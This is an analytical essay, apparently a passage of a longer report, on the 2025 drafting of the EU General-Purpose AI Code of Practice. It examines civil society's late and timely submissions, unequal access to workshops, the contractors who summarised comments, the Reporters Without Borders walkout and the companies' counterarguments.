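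### Opposing a chapter in March

Some organisations commented before the deadline but still too late to get what they wanted. On 21 March 2025, nine days before the last window closed, three organisations representing European journalists, literary translators and writers sent a joint letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen and the AI Board. They had also sent a letter in February, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025). The European Writers' Council, one of the three, complained that the third draft "continues to ignore the substantial feedback of the authors" and called it "toxic in its entirety" on transparency and copyright.

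The copyright chapter was fairly fixed by the third draft. The European Commission described it as the core measures of the second draft in a simpler and clearer form. Commenters could still hope to change a particular clause, but anyone who wanted a different chapter was about three months late. The writers who opposed the chapter had been taking part during those three months, which had not helped them much.

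The joint letter on fundamental rights published by 5Rights Foundation is undated, but it cites a letter of 25 March from the legislators who had negotiated the Act. Its signatories therefore sent it at most five days before the deadline, and apparently in April, after the deadline had passed. They acknowledged that they were writing at a "late stage".

The signatories of the letter from 5Rights Foundation and the others could hardly have written much sooner about discrimination, because the chairs made the change late, taking it off the mandatory list on 11 March. They had a better opportunity in January to object on child sexual abuse material and intimate images, because the second draft had already left both outside the mandatory list. They may well have used it, since they wrote that every signatory was "engaged in detailed argument across the Code".

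### One workshop for civil society

The chairs held their first workshop with providers before writing anything. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, at least 139 days later. Dinah van der Geest, who followed the drafting for the rights organisation Article 19, told the campaign groups' investigators that participants heard there that "there would only be minor changes possible". She concluded that the organisers regarded civil society's input as "secondary at best".

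Her account is fairly good evidence. She gave it under her own name within weeks of the event, and it fits the schedule, since the chairs still expected to finish in May. But it is one participant's recollection, and there seems to be no public record of the workshop that could confirm the wording.

If the organisers did warn that only small corrections were still possible, the warning was wrong. By July the chairs had cut the number of safety measures by about half and changed several important duties. A group that believed the warning would have asked for small corrections even though the text was about to change a great deal.

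One innocent explanation is that the chairs believed they had time only for minor changes because the legal deadline was a few weeks away, and then the delay gave them another two months. The other explanation is that larger changes remained possible for people with more influence.

A workshop in October would have been much more useful, because the chairs did not yet have a structure to defend. A rights group could have asked whether thresholds were a sensible way to deal with discrimination at all. By April, deciding that they were not would have meant starting again.

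### What the investigators could show

The April investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, is the main source for how the meetings worked. The investigators interviewed insiders, without saying how many, and analysed lobbying papers, some of them confidential. They quote several participants by name, mostly from groups that wanted a stricter Code, but no chair or company employee is quoted by name about the meetings. They also disclose an interest of their own: at least two of Corporate Europe Observatory's books were in a collection of pirated works that Meta used to train its models.

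Some of their claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim about the process | Whose word it rests on | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Providers had separate workshops with the chairs | Not in dispute | The Commission announced them |
| Other participants never received minutes of those workshops | Unnamed sources | The AI Office had undertaken to provide minutes |
| The AI Office sometimes avoided controversial questions | Unnamed sources | None |
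| Participants had no chat and could react to speakers only with emojis | Van der Geest, Article 19 | The Commission says that it invited a balanced set of participants to speak |
| Participants had no full list of who else was taking part | Nicole Pfister Fetz, European Writers' Council | None |
| Applications to speak about a document closed before participants had seen it | The investigators, without naming a source | None |
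| Many groups had one or two people for the whole process | The investigators, without naming a source | None, but it is plausible |

The investigators rely entirely on unnamed people for two of the most serious complaints, the missing minutes and the avoided questions. These sources may have had good reasons for staying anonymous, since they were still taking part and depended on the AI Office's goodwill. But readers cannot tell how many people made these complaints or whether they attended the same meetings.

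The system for choosing questions would have caused trouble even with the best intentions. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them through Slido, an online tool, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. About 350 organisations had no access to the provider workshops. Even if each of the ten questions came from a different one of them, about 340 would have no question considered at a given meeting, and neither would most of the hundreds of individual participants. Voting also favours questions that many people already understand. A precise question about how to measure elicitation effort would probably get fewer votes than a general one about copyright, although the chairs might have learned more from it.

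Groups could have improved their chances by agreeing on questions beforehand, but to do that they had to know who else was there. Pfister Fetz said she asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards. Companies could coordinate more easily. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in some of their requests.

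### Short notice and small staffs

The third draft arrived nearly a month late. According to the investigators, the AI Office told participants nothing about the delay until it emailed them the text. A large company can keep staff available to respond whenever a draft arrives, but a charity with one AI specialist may have already committed that person's time in March to other work.

The first comment window lasted ten working days after the day of publication, and the four working groups and the plenary met on five of them. A single employee who wanted to follow the whole Code had to attend those meetings, read 36 pages, consult colleagues, and write answers for dozens of measures in boxes that mostly held 500 characters. An unnamed source at a non-profit told the investigators that the big technology firms have more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Nobody seems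 to have counted, but the firms surely have the advantage in staff numbers.

Chatham House reports that even some who praised the process as inclusive saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers. These barriers need different remedies. A longer consultation period would help an organisation that understands model evaluation but is short of staff. It would do less for a human-rights lawyer who has never read a safety framework and needs someone to explain concepts such as risk tiers before she can raise objections.

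The fast pace was also a problem, and nobody involved in the drafting had chosen it. The Act allowed nine months for a code, and about two of them had passed by the kick-off plenary. Padova and Thess had asked for enough time for companies to coordinate internally, so industry disliked the pace as well, but it had more people to keep up with it.

The Commission assured Kroet that everyone used the same channels, which is true of the surveys and working groups but not of the provider workshops, which the Commission itself had announced.

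Unequal access may not have decided the outcome, however. Even if the AI Office had held a civil-society workshop for every provider workshop and circulated full minutes, the companies could still have refused to sign. An unnamed civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters therefore had to give them enough to get them to sign. If that is right, much of the companies' influence came from their ability to withhold their signatures, which civil-society groups could not match and fairer meetings would not have changed.

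### Who summarised the comments?

To help with the process, the AI Office hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Unnamed sources told the investigators that the contractors handled communications with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting.

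The chairs had three weeks for the replies to the first draft and can hardly have read every one in full, so the consultants' summaries mattered. A research finding that a respondent had cut to 500 characters might have reached a chair as half a line in a summary, or as one of 40 replies "in favour of stricter testing". Even neutral consultants could lose detail this way, and nobody has shown that these consultants distorted anything.

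The campaign groups objected that the consultants were not neutral. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The think tank's corporate members, which include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, was more cautious, saying that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the arrangement was not illegal but might be democratically problematic.

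Industry lawyers had worried about the same contract months earlier. In a November 2024 article for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Padova and Thess wrote that consultants could give administrative support, but that it would be a problem if they screened participants' input and drew conclusions from it. Since two sides that agreed on so little both objected, the AI Office would have been wise to publish what the contractors did. Wavestone declined to describe its work to the investigators, citing its customers' privacy.

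The campaign groups said they would file a formal complaint on 4 June 2025 with the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules. They could cite a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups also complained of getting no response from the Commission.

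No decision on this complaint appears to be public as of early October 2026. Even a quick decision would have made little difference to the Code, because the chairs finished the text 36 days after the planned filing date, and the Ombudsman can recommend changes but not order them.

### Reporters Without Borders walks out

On 2 April 2025, three days after the last comments were due, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the process. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* gives the organisation's two reasons: the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's overwhelming influence. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code contained not "a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under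 attack from hi-tech industry*).

That was too harsh, because harmful manipulation was one of the four mandatory risks and would cover at least some disinformation campaigns. But it does not cover a chatbot that invents news stories without anyone intending to deceive, which also concerned the organisation.

"We have not been heard," Bruttin said, adding that his organisation would not play the useful idiot. He meant that if it stayed, it would lend its name to a text it could not influence. Others saw the same danger but stayed. An unnamed representative told the investigators that taking part let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that even the minimum protections might be lost if civil society left.

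Reporters Without Borders' decision to walk out probably mattered less than it seemed to. The surveys were over, so the group gave up only the remaining meetings, and it got some press coverage in return. The final text restored a firmer duty to consider fundamental rights, but many others were asking for that, including several of the Act's negotiators, so there is no particular reason to credit the walkout.

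### The companies' case

Providers thought they were the ones with too little say. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Padova and Thess had made the argument at greater length in their November article. They wrote that providers were only about 4% of the participants, although they knew the technology best and were the only ones who would have to follow the Code. The lawyers argued that providers should have a more prominent role in the drafting because the Act gives them a larger part, and warned that the Code might fail in practice if others tried to "hijack" it.

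The drafters expected the safety chapter to bind between 5 and 15 companies, which is at most about 1.5% of 1,000 participants. If the chairs had decided by counting how many participants supported each position, those companies would have had good reason to complain.

The legal point also has some force. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that signed the joint letter on fundamental rights, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the Commission included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in exchange. That is a considerable concession from someone on the other side of the argument, and it means critics cannot simply call the provider workshops a breach of the rules.

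The companies' small share of the participants is a poor measure of their influence, because the chairs did not decide by counting how many participants were on each side. About 30 providers were invited to talk directly to the chairs, while the other 350 organisations competed for ten questions. Companies could also reach national governments and the Commission privately, as Google's complaint shows. Their knowledge of the technology is a good reason to hear them early and in detail. But several of the rules they disputed were about how much risk other people should bear, and technical knowledge is a weaker reason to let companies decide that.

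Padova and Thess also called the chairs and vice-chairs "academically skewed" and feared that practical experience would count for too little. This criticism deserves more attention than it got. The chairs' own retreat from the KPIs gives it some support, since people who had run a compliance department might have seen the loopholes sooner.

### Timely failures and late successes

Lateness does not seem to be the main reason the drafters passed over civil society's requests, because requests made on time did not consistently do better than late ones.

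Writers and journalists took part throughout but did not get what they wanted. On 27 March 2025 News Media Europe, which speaks for news publishers, said in its *Statement of concern regarding draft AI code of practice* that it was worried, "as a participant", about the quality, independence and fairness of the consultation. On 30 July the European Federation of Journalists and a coalition of other creators' groups said the months of negotiation had failed to address their main concerns. CDT, in its comments on the first draft, asked the chairs to remove the word "illegal" from the discrimination category, but they kept it.

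Supporters of outside evaluation, by contrast, spoke up in time and helped keep the requirement for it in the Code. In the second draft, the chairs acknowledged their persistence.

Politicians had the clearest late success. Brando Benifei and other negotiators of the Act wrote to Virkkunen on 25 March, while the comment window was still open, bypassing the chairs. A month later he was still asking the Commission to review the Code substantially before publishing it, according to *AI Act* (Szczepanski, 2025). Andrews reported that he later claimed some success on fundamental rights, and the final appendix partly supports that claim. The joint letter from civil society had asked for something similar at about the same time. It probably gave the politicians useful support, but Benifei sat in the Parliament that had passed the law, and the Commission had to keep working with him.

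Late timing therefore explains some failures much better than others. It was a real obstacle for research on methods, where the chairs were often undecided and would have welcomed a tested proposal. On copyright and the risk list, the chairs had heard the objections and decided against them, partly for legal reasons and probably also because they needed the companies' cooperation. A reply sent two months earlier might have changed a definition of rigour, but it is much less likely to have changed the balance between authors and AI companies.

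### Did the delay reopen the door?

By the end of April the Commission no longer expected to publish the code on 2 May. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* gave early summer as the new date and described a drafting process beset by criticism and intense lobbying. In principle, the extra ten weeks gave anyone who had been late a second chance to contribute.

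But they brought no new survey or public draft. Researchers could improve their papers between March and May, but they had no new text to apply them to. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati complained that some US companies had reportedly seen a new draft.

The *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), from the French Senate's European Affairs Committee, is dated 14 May, eight weeks before the Code came out. The European Commission (2025) said in its reply that it had analysed the opinion attentively, but the reply is dated 18 August, 39 days after the text was final. A doctoral student had little reason to expect a faster answer than a committee of a national parliament. Officials may still have read the opinion in May and passed it on to the chairs.

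*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), an analysis for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, reports that working-group experts noticed a distinct loss of transparency from around the third draft. They had not complained of this at the start. This agrees with the campaign groups' account, though the two may not be fully independent. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their help, and people from both organisations also comment in the April investigation.

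Still, they think the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully and inclusively. They attribute part of the trouble to EU legislation, which does not regulate how to draw up a code of practice, so the Commission could decide who got a workshop and when. They want official rules for the next code.

After 10 July, there was no obvious way to get the Code changed, even with a good objection. A member of the European Parliament pointed out that the Code seemed to excuse some providers from keeping information about energy consumption that the Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry, the Commission had answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. A correction to a single clause now has to wait for a revision. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS asks for the three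 chapters to be updated separately, and for the Commission to work with civil society and academics instead of repeating what WITNESS calls a "closed-doors process" with industry. With separate updates, a change to the testing rules would not have to wait for an agreement on copyright.

### Academics on both sides of the table

Complaints about the process often group campaigners with academics, but the two were in quite different positions. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, written by unnamed lobbyists, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society", meaning the chairs, most of whom were researchers. From the viewpoint of a company's policy department, academics had not arrived too late, because they were writing the text.

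Researchers in the chairs' own fields could often miss a deadline and still have their work reach the drafters. The International AI Safety Report and Uuk and colleagues' survey each missed a comment window, but each had one of the Code's 13 drafters as a co-author. Neither case shows favouritism, since people use what they have read, and most researchers on AI evaluation could reach one of the 13 with an email or two.

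Other academics, like the campaigners, were outside the group drafting the Code. At least four signatories of the joint letter gave a university or research affiliation, including Karine Caunes, an expert in EU law and editor-in-chief of the *European Law Journal*. But the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for systemic risk included no lawyers and took their legal advice from the AI Office. An engineer with a late result on sandbagging needed to convince one of nine colleagues that it was sound, whereas a legal scholar who thought the chairs had misread the definition of systemic risk had to persuade them to depart from the advice of the office that would later judge whether their Code was adequate.
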